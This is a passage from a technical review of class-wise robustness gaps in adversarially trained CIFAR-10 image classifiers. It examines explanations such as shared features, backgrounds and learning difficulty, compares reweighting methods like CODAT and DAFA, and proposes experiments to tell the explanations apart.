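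The two groups could also arise if the ten classes formed pairs, each with one slightly harder class. Adversarial training would widen the small difference within each pair, which could leave five classes with clearly higher robust accuracy than the other five. This would also fit the observation in *DAFA* that a hard class gains more from a small shift of its boundary with a near neighbour than from an equal shift of its boundary with a distant class.

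CIFAR-10 does not fit this pattern, since the classes in each of its most obvious similar pairs (cat and dog, automobile and truck, airplane and ship) belong to the same group. In the standard network of Tian and colleagues, accuracy under PGD differs by less than one point between airplane and ship, and by about five between automobile and truck. The position of the boundary between two weak classes can raise accuracy on one and lower it on the other, but it can't make both weak.

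Boundaries between the weak and strong groups account for a substantial part of cat's errors. In the TRADES network under Temperature-PGD, 449 of the 1,000 attacked cats are classified as bird, deer or dog, and 289 as one of the six strong classes. Moving cat's boundaries with all six strong classes out of the attacker's reach would raise its robust accuracy from 26.2% to at most 55.1%, about the level of frog. The gain would be smaller than that because the attack could push some of those images into another weak class.

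Boundary placement could explain the low group only if the boundaries between its four classes and the other six all favored the six, by similar amounts. That could happen if bird, cat, deer and dog were all much more spread out than the rest. *DAFA* found no apparent relation between within-class variance and robust accuracy, which doesn't support an explanation based on spread but doesn't rule it out either. The theory concerns the spread of the images along the direction that separates two classes, whereas *DAFA* measured variance in the features of a trained network over all directions, including those in which a class can vary greatly without getting closer to another class.

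The negative result is stronger evidence against variance as the source of difficulty than against the idea that boundaries favour the easier class. Xu and colleagues' argument depends only on the hard class having fewer images to save near the boundary than the easy class, and unequal variance is one convenient way to produce that difference. If robust features were less reliable for some classes, those classes would be harder even with equal variance. Whether the four weak classes share this problem depends on which features the network can use to distinguish them.

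## Shared features, backgrounds and the course of training

Adversarial training makes a network rely less on faint features and more on coarser ones. If the coarser features separate some classes well but leave others nearly indistinguishable, the class accuracies could split into two groups even though they were almost equal under ordinary training.

### Animals and vehicles inside robust networks

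Adversarial training does produce one clear two-part structure. Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, found that robust networks group the CIFAR-10 classes into animals and vehicles, while ordinarily trained networks do not. To show this, they turned each trained network into a linear one. They kept its weights, removed the activation functions and batch normalisation, and replaced maximum pooling with average pooling. Each class score then becomes a weighted sum of the image's 3,072 colour values, plus a constant. With W_i for the list of weights for class i, they compared every pair of classes by the cosine

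$$C_{ij}=\frac{W_i\cdot W_j}{\lVert W_i\rVert\,\lVert W_j\rVert}$$

This measure is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In robust networks, it was close to 1 for two animal classes or two vehicle classes, and close to −1 for an animal class and a vehicle class. Similar groupings appeared on STL-10 and on subsets of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

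A network without its non-linear parts only roughly approximates the original, so Bai and colleagues also trained a classifier that was linear from the start. It classified only 20.8% of attacked images correctly, but its results showed the blocks too. A linear classifier can only add up colour values at fixed positions, so it detects fur or wheels poorly. Its blocks probably reflect average differences in colour and layout between animal and vehicle pictures.

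They then strengthened the grouping with a penalty that pulls the scores of the classes in each superclass towards their common average. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.6% to 47.2% at the most robust point of training and from 41.9% to 43.2% at the end. These small gains are averages over all classes, so they don't show whether the weak animal classes gained or lost.

The blocks divide the classes into six animals and four vehicles, so they group frog and horse with the four weak classes, although both have high robust accuracy. The cosines can't explain the gap in robust accuracy either. Values near 1 and −1 mean that all ten weight lists lie almost along a single line, so the linearised network treats frog and cat nearly alike, apart from scale. Yet frog's robust accuracy is 32 points higher than cat's in the standard network of Tian and colleagues. The blocks help to explain which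 classes an attack confuses, and therefore some of the unevenness, but not the split into four weak classes and six strong ones.

### Features that several classes share

A robust network must still tell the animal classes apart, but several of them share some of the features it uses. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) calls a feature cross-class if several classes share it, as automobile and truck share wheels, and class-specific if it belongs to only one.

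To measure how much a network uses shared features, they split each class score into contributions. For an attacked image x of class i, the attribution vector is

$$A_i(x)=\big(g_1(x)W_{i1},\;\dots,\;g_n(x)W_{in}\big)$$

where g₁ to g_n are the features in the penultimate layer and W now holds the weights of the last layer. They averaged this vector over the attacked test images of each class and took the cosine between every two classes. The sum of all positive cosines is the class attribution similarity (CAS). Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs, so its maximum is 90. The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 that they trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs.

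| Stage of training | CAS | Average per pair | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 | 0.19 | 36.9 |
| Most robust checkpoint | 25.6 | 0.28 | 47.8 |
| Last epoch | 9.0 | 0.10 | 42.5 |

Robust overfitting is the loss of robustness late in training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that error on attacked CIFAR-10 test images rose by 8.2 points between the best checkpoint and the end of training. Wei, Guo and Wang attribute this to the network discarding shared features. A wheel raises the score for truck as well as for automobile, which keeps the training loss above its minimum. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by ignoring wheels and relying on features of one class and memorised details of the training images. In one example, the best checkpoint responds to a whole car, including its wheels,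 while the last checkpoint responds only to the roof.

Their synthetic model has three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes has one feature in common. A feature that is present has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and an absent one is zero. The classifier gives weight w₁ to the class-specific features and w₂ to the shared ones. Training minimises the average lead of the best wrong class under an attack of size ε, plus a penalty λ(w₁² + w₂²)/2 on large weights. For ε below μ/2, the solution is

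$$w_1=\frac{\mu-2\epsilon}{\lambda},\qquad w_2=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{\mu-2\epsilon-\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}}{\lambda}\right)$$

The shared features get less weight because each of them also raises the score of a wrong class. The loss counts whichever wrong class gained more, and this costs σ/√π on average. But the classifier would be more accurate if it used them fully. The probability that the correct class beats a given wrong class under attack is

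$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-2\epsilon}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{w_1+w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}}\right)$$

which is highest when the two weights are equal. With μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.3, the probability is 87.1% for equal weights, 84.0% for the weights that training chooses and 78.8% without shared features.

The model shows how lower training loss can accompany lower accuracy, but not that this causes robust overfitting in real networks. The measurements only partly support this explanation. At the last epoch the network uses fewer shared features than at epoch 10, yet it is 5.6 points more robust. Stronger support comes from the finding that CAS barely fell when Wei, Guo and Wang trained on softened labels from another network, a method that also reduces robust overfitting.

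All three classes in the model have the same number of relatives and therefore the same accuracy. The paper does not extend the model to a class with many relatives, so what follows is an inference. A feature that cat and dog share raises both scores equally, so it can't help to tell them apart. If two classes in the model shared both of their non-specific features with each other, only their class-specific features would separate them. The correct class would then win 78.8% of the time, whatever the weights. A class with many close relatives therefore has less usable evidence to distinguish it from each of them.

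Such a class won't necessarily lose the most accuracy when the network drops shared features. A feature common to deer and horse helps to tell deer from cat, so losing it would lower accuracy on deer. But features common to all the animals never helped to separate deer from cat. The model doesn't show which effect is larger.

The size of the late decline also limits what it can explain. Average robust accuracy falls by 5.3 points between the best checkpoint and the last. Even if the whole decline fell on four of the ten classes, each would lose about 13 points, less than half of the 28.8 points between the two groups in the standard network. (This assumes that no other class gains.)

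The threshold in the model does not create two kinds of class either. The weight on shared features declines smoothly until it reaches zero at a certain budget. Classes with slightly different values of μ and σ would have slightly different accuracies, so this account also explains the unevenness but not the gap between the two groups.

Benz and colleagues also attribute the unevenness partly to shared features. Their CIFAR-100 network often confused the classes of the "people" superclass with one another, but almost never with reptiles. They also found that ordinarily trained networks of different architectures are more accurate on the same classes. For each CIFAR-10 network, they listed how far each class's accuracy was above or below the network's average, and the cosine similarity between any two networks' lists was above 0.93. Changing the optimiser, learning-rate schedule or weight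 decay made even less difference. Like the same consistency among robust networks, this suggests that the unevenness comes from the data, but it doesn't show that shared features are the cause.

Benz and colleagues then tested whether uneven class accuracies depend on the features being robust, meaning that an attacker can't reverse them. They used an adversarially trained network to generate a training set with mainly robust features, and an ordinary network to generate one with mainly non-robust features. A ResNet-18 trained on either set had uneven class accuracies, so they concluded that the robustness of the features has little to do with the unevenness.

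That conclusion goes further than the test supports. Class accuracy is uneven on both sets, so neither kind of feature is the only source of the unevenness, but adversarial training could still increase it by leaving some classes with few robust features. The test also measures class accuracy in general, not the gap under attack, so it is not direct evidence about the two groups.

### Backgrounds

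Some of the features that classes share may come from the background rather than from the animals or vehicles. Tian and colleagues suspected this because robust networks do far better on MNIST, where every digit has the same plain background, than on CIFAR-10. They gave the MNIST digits coloured backgrounds, with some digits sharing a colour. Networks given ordinary training remained about as accurate as before. After adversarial training, attacks made networks mistake digits for others with the same background colour, which 2 shared with 3 but not with 5.

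In this experiment, changing the backgrounds also changed the confusions. This is good evidence that backgrounds can determine which classes a robust network confuses. However, the perturbation budget was extreme, at half the colour range, so we can infer little from the experiment about how much backgrounds matter at 8/255.

Their second experiment used the normal budget. They noticed that the most robust cat images had pure white backgrounds, so they replaced the background of all 1,000 test cats with white. Their TRADES network's accuracy on cats under Temperature-PGD rose from 26.2% to 40.3%. Its accuracy on cats that weren't attacked rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%. The table shows how the network classified the attacked cats.

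| Predicted class | Original background | White background |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 262 | 403 |
| Dog | 254 | 136 |
| Frog | 139 | 116 |
| Deer | 113 | 80 |
| Bird | 82 | 72 |
| Horse | 53 | 38 |
| All four vehicles | 97 | 155 |

Misclassifications as each of the other animals fell, while misclassifications as vehicles rose by more than half, mostly because the network labelled more cats as airplanes. This suggests that the network associates plain bright backgrounds with vehicles and the original backgrounds with animals in general.

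Part of the gain may come from a weaker attack. White is the top of the colour range, so an attacker who must produce a valid image can darken white pixels but not brighten them. This halves the range of changes the attacker can make to the background. A mid-grey background would have avoided this. The experiment also covered only cats. If white backgrounds raised every class by 14 points, the gap would not change. Even at 40.3%, cat would still be in the low group, between bird at 36.7% and dog at 43.0%.

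Evidence from other datasets depends on the type of attack used in training. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) measured how much accuracy networks lose on ImageNet-9, a nine-class dataset, when each object appears on a background from another class. Nine of ten networks trained with a limit on the overall length of the change to an image (L2) relied more on backgrounds than ordinary networks did. Only five of ten did when training instead limited the change to each colour value (L∞), as on CIFAR-10 here.

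Backgrounds could produce two groups if bird, cat, deer and dog appeared in similar settings and the other six classes each had a distinctive one. Nobody has tested this. Existing experiments show only that backgrounds can change which class a model mistakes an image for, and can contribute to one class's low robust accuracy.

### Learning difficulty

Another explanation is based on how easily a network learns each class. Ahn compared two CIFAR-100 classes, chair and fox. Networks learned chair steadily at every training budget, and even at the largest budget their clean accuracy on chair stayed close to an ordinary network's. For fox, accuracy on the training images fluctuated throughout training. Networks given standard adversarial training at large budgets correctly classified fewer than 20% of unaltered test foxes. Ahn concluded that some classes are inherently harder to learn, that adversarial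 training magnifies the difference, and that stable learning of a class's unaltered images predicts its robustness.

The standard deviation of clean accuracy across the 100 classes was 12.7 points after ordinary training and 21.6 after standard adversarial training, which fits the idea of magnification. The claim about prediction is less secure because it rests on training curves for ten classes, with no measure of how well the rule works across all 100. Most of those curves also come from adversarially trained networks, so the predictor is not independent of the outcome.

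An apparent difference in attack strength is a simpler explanation for Ahn's most striking example of overfitting. A network trained at 1/255 ended with over 80% robust accuracy on training foxes and 0% on test foxes. The training figure apparently comes from the 1/255 attack, but the test attack used 8/255. Networks trained at such a small budget have little robustness at 8/255 on most classes, so the comparison doesn't isolate overfitting.

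CIFAR-10 provides better evidence that hard images contribute to overfitting. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) sorted the training images into ten groups by difficulty. Late in training, the loss fell fastest on harder groups, just as robust error on the test set rose. Lee and colleagues found that a robust network could classify up to 100% of the 5,000 hardest training images correctly under attack if it had trained on them, but 0% if it had not, which they call memorisation. The 0% is less surprising given that the images were chosen because networks most often got them wrong during training.

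Removing the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4%, while removing the 10,000 easiest lowered it to 49.7%. Hard images therefore lower robust accuracy somewhat, but the effect is small compared with the gap between the two groups of classes.

### Difficulty as a cause or as another name

Explaining unequal class accuracy by "difficulty" risks being circular. Lee and colleagues measure difficulty by a network's errors during training. If the network is adversarially trained, "cat is a hard class" means little more than that such networks make many mistakes on cats. *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025) coins the term "hardness imbalance" for uneven learning difficulty across images or classes, and proposes it as an explanation for unequal accuracy in balanced datasets. This explanation carries the same risk unless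 difficulty is measured by something other than the network's errors.

Difficulty would be a genuine cause if one could measure it without adversarial training and use it to predict robustness. Results from Lee and colleagues, who trained networks on only the 10,000 hardest or 10,000 easiest images, give this limited support. With ordinary training, clean test accuracy was almost the same, at 77.6% after training on the hardest images and 78.5% after training on the easiest. With adversarial training at 8/255, it was 19.9% and 61.6%. This gap may arise partly because the hardest images come mostly from a few classes. Still, images that are nearly useless for adversarial training can work well for ordinary training, so their difficulty depends heavily on the attack.

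The proposed remedy gives similar evidence. It softens the labels of hard images to reduce memorisation. Robust accuracy rose from 51.8% to 54.0% when errors during adversarial training determined which images were hard, but only to 52.9% when the difficulty scores came from ordinary training. Difficulty scores from ordinary training therefore only partly indicate which images cause trouble under attack.

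The weakest class also changes with the type of disturbance. In a ResNet-56 that Benz and colleagues tested, cat was weakest under an adversarial attack, but dog was weakest under most natural corruptions, such as frost and pixelation. With added random noise, frog had by far the highest accuracy, and the network labelled many images of other classes as frogs. A class can therefore score high partly because the network predicts it often, as well as because it is easy to recognise. This may help to put frog in the high group under attack, but that would need to be checked.

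An explanation would have to identify a property of the images that makes a class hard. Kaushik, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Balanced Data, Imbalanced Spectra*, propose one candidate, the spectrum of a class, which describes how much its features vary in each direction. They derived exact error rates for each class in a mixture model and compared spectra with class gaps in 11 pretrained networks. They studied ordinary classification, but one can at least measure a spectrum without counting errors.

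Difficulty, even when measured well, would explain the two groups only if the classes had two distinct levels of it. Lee and colleagues assume in their theory that images are either normal, with a robust feature, or hard, without any. They acknowledge that real images may not divide so cleanly. In their experiments, removing hard images helped up to about a fifth of the training set, and removing more began to hurt. These results don't show that whole classes fall into two kinds.

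## What happens to the peaks when weak classes get more weight

Standard adversarial training and TRADES minimise an average in which every class counts equally. Several later methods give weak classes more weight, stronger attacks during training, or both. Researchers designed these methods to help weak classes, but the results can also help test why the classes split into two groups. If equal weighting creates the low group, unequal weighting should be able to eliminate it. If the split comes from the images, unequal weighting may bring the groups closer but probably won't merge them.

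### How CODAT chooses the weights

Zhi and colleagues compared seven methods in order to test their own, Class Optimal Distribution Adversarial Training (CODAT). It trains the network for the least favourable mix of classes within a set limit:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{p}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k R_k \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{(p_k-1/K)^2}{1/K}\le\eta$$

Here R_k is the average loss on attacked images of class k, p_k is its weight, and K is the number of classes. The weights must add up to 1. The sum on the right is the χ² divergence, which measures how far the weights are from equal. With η = 0, every weight is 1/K, as in standard adversarial training on balanced data. With η = K − 1, all the weight can go to the class with the highest loss.

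Zhi and colleagues solved the inner maximisation exactly. If R̄ is the mean of the class losses and s their standard deviation, the weights are

$$p_k=\frac1K\left[1+\sqrt{\eta}\;\frac{R_k-\bar R}{s}\right]$$

and the whole objective reduces to

$$\min_\theta\;\bar R+\sqrt{\eta\, s^2}$$

CODAT therefore adds a direct penalty on the spread between classes. The class weights depend only on how many standard deviations a class lies from the mean, so a weak class's weight does not shrink just because the classes move closer together.

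Suppose the losses are 0.6 for ship, 0.9 for dog and 1.5 for cat. Their mean is 1.0 and their variance 0.14.

| | Loss | Weight at η = 0 | Weight at η = 0.3 | Weight at η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.138 | −0.171 |
| Dog | 0.9 | 0.333 | 0.285 | 0.207 |
| Cat | 1.5 | 0.333 | 0.577 | 0.963 |
| Weighted loss | | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.53 |

At η = 0.3, cat has about four times the weight of ship. At η = 2, the formula gives ship a negative weight, so training would push the network to get worse at ships. The weighted loss of 1.53 is also higher than the loss of any single class, which is impossible for a real mix of classes. Zhi and colleagues state that weights can't be negative but don't enforce this when solving for them. In this example, the solution is valid only up to η = 0.875.

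Substituting the PGD error rates of Tian and colleagues' standard network for the losses gives a rough idea of the weights on CIFAR-10. At η = 0.3, the value Zhi and colleagues chose for ResNet-18, cat would get 19.8% of the weight and automobile 2.9%. The four weak classes' combined share would rise from 40% to 65%. Automobile's weight would turn negative at about η = 0.6.

Zhi and colleagues tried values of η up to 2.0. Average robust accuracy fell throughout, while worst-class accuracy first rose and then fell. They attribute the later fall to overly cautious training, but negative weights on the strong classes could also contribute.

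### Seven methods under the same attack

Four of the other methods in the comparison also try to help weak classes:

- FRL (Fair Robust Learning), from Xu and colleagues, checks each class on held-out images. If a class's error exceeds the average by more than a set amount, FRL raises its weight, its training budget ε, or both.
- BAT (Balance Adversarial Training) comes from Sun, Xu and colleagues, in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*. It stops each attack once the image crosses the decision boundary, trains on the versions just before and just after the crossing, and pushes the network's outputs on both towards equal probabilities for all classes.
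- WAT and CFOL both aim to minimise the loss of the worst class. They use the Hedge algorithm, which repeatedly shifts weight towards classes with high losses. WAT measures the classes on a validation set, while CFOL updates its weights continually during training.

The table gives the results of Zhi and colleagues for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Method | Average robust accuracy (%) | Worst-class robust accuracy (%) | Difference (points) |
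|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.01 | 18.80 | 28.2 |
| TRADES | 49.52 | 24.50 | 25.0 |
| FRL | 46.09 | 26.40 | 19.7 |
| BAT | 44.90 | 21.90 | 23.0 |
| CFOL | 43.01 | 22.10 | 20.9 |
| WAT | 46.80 | 30.90 | 15.9 |
| CODAT | 46.57 | 32.30 | 14.3 |

CODAT raises worst-class accuracy by 13.5 points over standard training and lowers the average by only 0.4. The class that was weakest under standard training gained at least 13.5 points, so the other nine must have lost at least 17.5 points combined. Compared with TRADES, CODAT lowers average accuracy by 3 points and raises worst-class accuracy by 7.8, a larger loss for a smaller gain.

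Some of the other gains depend on which attack is used to measure them. CFOL's worst-class accuracy is higher than standard training's by 10.3 points under PGD-100 but only 3.3 points under AutoAttack. For BAT, Sun and colleagues measured a rise in worst-class accuracy from 18.8% to 29.7% under a 20-step PGD attack, whereas Zhi and colleagues found a gain of 3.1 points under AutoAttack. One possible reason is that BAT deliberately flattens the network's outputs near the boundary, and PGD often stalls on flat outputs.

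Zhi and colleagues measure the trade-off between average and worst-class accuracy with a fairness elasticity coefficient. It is the exponential of the relative gain in worst-class accuracy divided by the exponential of the relative loss in average accuracy. Because the changes are relative, a tiny gain from a very low base can score highly. On CIFAR-100, CODAT scored 2.81 when it raised the worst class from 1% to 2%, or one more image out of 100. On CIFAR-10, it scored only 2.03, although it protected at least 135 more images of the weakest class.

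On the other two datasets, CODAT raised worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack from 31.9% to 38.6% on SVHN and from 5.8% to 13.3% on STL-10. Average accuracy fell by 1.0 point on SVHN and 4.3 points on STL-10, so raising the worst class can lower the average more than it did on CIFAR-10.

A larger network makes little difference to CODAT's worst class. Replacing the ResNet-18 with a WideResNet-34-10 raises CODAT's average accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.6 points, to 50.2%, but raises its worst-class accuracy by only 1.1 points, to 33.4%. Most of the extra robustness evidently goes to classes other than the weakest. CODAT's lead over the other methods does grow with the larger network, and Zhi and colleagues suggest that CODAT can use the extra capacity for difficult classes.

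### Closer peaks and merged groups

Of the seven methods, CODAT leaves the smallest distance between the two peaks, but Zhi and colleagues still report two.

The average and worst-class robust accuracies are enough to confirm part of this without the plot. After CODAT, every class has a robust accuracy of at least 32.3%, so the four weakest also average at least 32.3%. Given the overall average, the other six can average at most 56.1%, so the group means differ by at most 23.8 points. After standard training, they differ by about 32 points if the six strong classes average 60%. The training objective therefore affects the size of the gap.

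CODAT's average and worst-class accuracy aren't enough to tell whether the groups have merged. Ten classes spaced evenly from 32.3% to 60.8% would match both numbers, but so would four classes between 32.3% and 36% with the other six near 55%. Only the second arrangement has a gap between groups, of nearly 20 points.

The number of peaks is also a poor measure of progress, because it doesn't change when every class's accuracy moves toward the average by the same proportion. Suppose a method halved each class's distance from the average in Tian and colleagues' standard network. Cat's accuracy would rise from 25.3% to 38.7%, and the gap between bird and frog would shrink from 18.3 to 9.2 points, but the dip statistic would still be 0.133. A smoothed plot would also keep the same number of peaks if its bandwidth shrank in proportion to the spread, as it does under the usual automatic rules.

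CODAT penalises the standard deviation of the class losses, and one way to reduce it is to shrink all the differences between classes by the same proportion. If CODAT does this, we would expect two peaks to remain. A better measure of merging is the gap between the two groups as a share of the full range. This share was 40% in the standard network and would fall if the weak classes caught up with the strong ones.

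### Moving weight between similar classes

Most of these methods help a weak class at the expense of whichever classes have low errors, including distant ones such as truck. *DAFA* instead takes most of the weight from similar classes. After 70 of 110 epochs of training, it records p_i(j), the average probability that the network gives to class j for attacked images of class i. For every pair in which i is the harder class, it then moves

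$$\lambda\; p_i(j)\,p_j(j)$$

from the weight of j to the weight of i. All weights start at 1, and their sum does not change.

Suppose the network gives attacked cat images an average probability of 0.25 for dog and 0.02 for truck, and gives attacked dog and truck images average probabilities of 0.40 and 0.65 for their correct classes. With λ = 1, a weight of 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10 moves from dog to cat, but only 0.02 × 0.65 = 0.013 moves from truck to cat. Each class's resulting weight multiplies both its ordinary loss and its perturbation budget in training, so a class with a weight of 1.2 trains with a budget of 9.6/255 instead of 8/255.

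*DAFA* compares this rule with earlier methods on a ResNet-18, using an adaptive version of AutoAttack. All the methods build on TRADES. One earlier method, CFA, by Wei, Wang and colleagues, adjusts each class's budget and robustness weight during training. The attack and training details differ from those of Zhi and colleagues, so the figures can be compared only within each table.

| Method | Average robust accuracy (%) | Worst-class robust accuracy (%) |
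|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 49.8 | 21.3 |
| FRL | 44.7 | 25.8 |
| BAT | 45.9 | 17.8 |
| WAT | 46.3 | 28.6 |
| CFA | 50.8 | 27.6 |
| DAFA | 49.1 | 30.5 |

DAFA beats FRL by 4.7 points in worst-class accuracy and 4.4 points in average accuracy, and it beats WAT by 2.0 and 2.8 points. CFA has a higher average, partly because it averages the network's weights during training. When DAFA uses the same weight averaging in CFA's training setup, its accuracy is 30.5% in the worst class and 50.1% on average.

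These results support the idea that exchanges among similar classes lose less accuracy than restraining distant ones. They do not fully isolate the effect of similarity, because the methods also differ in how much weight they move and when.

Most of DAFA's gain comes from the weights on the ordinary loss, which alone raise the worst class's accuracy to 28.1%. Larger attack budgets for weak classes alone raise it to 23.6%. With standard adversarial training in place of TRADES, the larger budgets lower it from 18.3% to 15.2%. *DAFA* suggests that the difference arises because TRADES also trains on unaltered images. Without that training, the model may assign the region around a weak class's unaltered images to a third class.

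Evening out robust accuracy within the low group can raise the worst class without bringing the two groups closer, as with the exchange between cat and dog. If each of the four weak classes in Tian and colleagues' TRADES network had the group's average robust accuracy, cat would rise from 26.2% to 35.4% under Temperature-PGD. DAFA's worst class reaches slightly less, 34.2%, on a WideResNet. The networks and attacks differ, but a gain of this size could come almost entirely from evening out the low group.

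*TRIX* (Medi, Jung and Keuper, 2025) combines DAFA's weights with a change to the attack used in training. For strong classes, the attack pushes each image towards one randomly chosen wrong class, while for weak classes it can push the image towards any wrong class. Pushing an image towards a random class is usually harder than pushing it towards the nearest one, so the strong classes train against weaker attacks.

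On CIFAR-10, under the adaptive AutoAttack, worst-class accuracy was 23.1% for TRADES, 30.2% for DAFA and 32.7% for TRIX. Average accuracy stayed between 49.1% and 49.7%. On STL-10, TRIX improved on DAFA by 0.4 points, less than the variation of about 1.3 points between runs. On CIFAR-100, worst-class accuracy was 1.5% for TRADES, 2.4% for DAFA and 2.9% for TRIX.

Most of TRIX's advantage over TRADES comes from the weights it takes from DAFA. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 with PGD, changing only the type of attack raised the worst class's robust accuracy from 26.8% to 28.2%. DAFA's weights and budgets raised it to 36.5%, and the full TRIX method raised it to 38.9%.

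### Whether reweighting is too weak a test

The two peaks may survive because their cause lies in the data, or because reweighting is too weak to remove a cause that lies in training. The size of the weights gives little support to the second explanation. In the rough calculation for CODAT, cat gets nearly seven times the weight of automobile, and much stronger reweighting backfires. DAFA shows the same pattern. With λ at 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, worst-class accuracy is 26.1%, 30.5%, 32.0% and 29.3%, while average accuracy falls from 49.5% to 47.4% over that range.

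This decline doesn't prove that the weak classes have reached a limit. Giving weak classes much more weight may help cat so much that another class becomes the worst, and neither set of figures shows which class is worst at each setting.

A large weight can also have little effect on robustness. Xu and colleagues split each class's error under attack into clean error and boundary error, as TRADES does. When they trained networks with up to 4.5 times the usual weight on deer's boundary error, that error fell but deer's clean error rose, so the extra weight mostly replaced one kind of error with the other. Increasing deer's training budget reduced its boundary error without raising its clean error.

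Reweighting alone shows the same weakness in their main results. With a tolerance of five points, it cut the highest clean error of any class from 33.8% to 22.5%, but the highest boundary error only from 55.9% to 54.2%. Combining it with larger budgets cut the highest boundary error to 44.5%. Worst-class robust accuracy under PGD rose from 17.3% to 30.5%, and the average rose by 3.7 points. A method that uses only weights, such as CODAT, may therefore miss gains that a different intervention could achieve.

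CODAT also sets its weights from noisy estimates of each class's loss. It recalculates these for each batch of 128 training images, which contains about 13 images per class on CIFAR-10 and about one on CIFAR-100, so on CIFAR-100 it is closer to weighting individual images than classes. Training losses can also be a poor guide to which class is weakest on test images, since Jin and colleagues found that the weakest class differed between the training and test sets.

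Sun and colleagues went further and removed classes altogether. With all ten classes, standard adversarial training gave an average robust accuracy of 47.1% under PGD and a worst-class accuracy of 18.8%. Removing automobile, frog, ship and truck still left the worst-class accuracy at only 19.5%. When they instead removed bird, cat, deer and dog, the average was 64.3% and the worst class scored 50.7%.

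Removing four strong classes goes further than any reweighting method, because those classes no longer influence training and the model can no longer choose them as wrong answers. If competition with them were the main reason for the weakest class's low accuracy, that accuracy should have risen substantially. Training on 30,000 images instead of 50,000 may have hidden some improvement, but the result still suggests that the model mainly confuses the weakest class with the remaining classes, which included all four weak animals.

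This fits DAFA's success with trade-offs among similar classes, and it suggests that the cause lies in the images rather than in the equal weighting. It doesn't show that the images fall into two kinds, because the weakest class could also remain vulnerable to its neighbours without the strong classes if difficulty varied smoothly.

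## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

Published tests of these explanations have mostly followed one or two classes at a time. The table shows what each explanation predicts for six larger experiments. "Proposed" means no published study appears to have run the experiment. "Partly done" means someone has run a version that leaves the main question open.

| Experiment | Chance pattern among ten classes | Class similarity | Boundary placement | Shared features | Learning difficulty |
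|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of ten-class problems (proposed) | Two groups in about 5% of problems | Two groups where some classes form a tight block | Two groups where several hard classes border easy ones | Two groups where some classes have few robust features of their own | The same classes weak in every problem |
| Different company for a class (partly done) | – | A class gains when any similar class leaves | A class gains mainly when an easier neighbour leaves | A class can lose when a relative leaves | Little change |
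| Merged or split labels (partly done) | – | Merging strengthens a class and splitting weakens it | Errors towards strong classes stay the same | Merging also reduces errors towards other classes | A merged class stays weak and a split class stays strong |
| Training budget raised from zero (partly done) | – | Gap opens gradually | Hard classes lose while easy ones gain | Gap opens fastest where faint features fail | Ordinary clean accuracy already shows the groups |
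| Synthetic classes (partly done) | – | Grouped distances are enough | Two levels of spread are needed | Overlapping features are needed | – |
| Regression over 100 or more classes (proposed) | Accuracies form one continuous range | Distance predicts robustness | Spread towards neighbours predicts it | Feature overlap predicts it | Ordinary clean accuracy predicts it best |

The chance explanation has few entries because it accounts only for the gap between the two groups, and it is compatible with any reason for cat having lower robust accuracy than ship. The similarity and shared-features explanations make nearly the same predictions in several rows because classes that look alike usually share features, so some of these experiments will not separate them.

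### Controls for every experiment

The test for two groups has to be fixed before anyone sees the accuracies. One simple choice is the gap in the middle as a share of the full range. With the ten class accuracies in ascending order, A₍₁₎ to A₍₁₀₎, let

$$G=\max_{j=4,5,6}\;\frac{A_{(j+1)}-A_{(j)}}{A_{(10)}-A_{(1)}}$$

and count a problem as split if G exceeds 0.40. Ten accuracies scattered evenly at random would pass that mark about 5% of the time. Among the PGD results of Tian and colleagues, MART passes at 0.46, the standard network just misses at 0.395, and TRADES and HE are both at 0.30. The requirement of at least four classes on each side comes from looking at CIFAR-10, so the rule is a fair test only on other sets of classes. The dip test can run alongside it.

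The experiments could reasonably handle random variation as *DAFA* does. Each of its main results averages 15 checkpoints, taken after each of the last five epochs of three training runs. The learning rate drops only at epochs 100 and 105 of 110, which leaves little time for robust overfitting. Another way to limit robust overfitting is to stop training when average robust accuracy on held-out images peaks. Stopping when the worst class's robust accuracy peaks would be a mistake, because it would select moments when the gap happens to be small.

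Final figures should come from AutoAttack. An experiment with hundreds of networks can use PGD on all of them and AutoAttack on a random tenth, to check that G doesn't depend on the attack.

Two-class experiments cost less to run, but their results can mislead. In *DAFA*, networks trained to separate birds from cats did better on the class with the larger training budget, under both TRADES and standard adversarial training. With all ten classes, this no longer held for the weakest class under standard adversarial training.

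The GPU-time estimates below are rough. They assume that training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with ten attack steps takes five hours on one RTX 3090, the graphics card that Zhi and colleagues used. Attacking the finished networks would take extra time.

### Hundreds of ten-class problems

A proposed experiment is to draw 300 sets of ten classes, train a network adversarially on each, and count in how many networks the classes' robust accuracies split into two groups. Chance alone would produce about 15 such networks. If the sets were independent, more than about 22 would be hard to attribute to chance.

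The rule would miss many real splits, but that matters less with 300 problems. If every problem had groups as far apart and as compact as those in the standard CIFAR-10 network, G would exceed 0.40 in about 120 of the 300.

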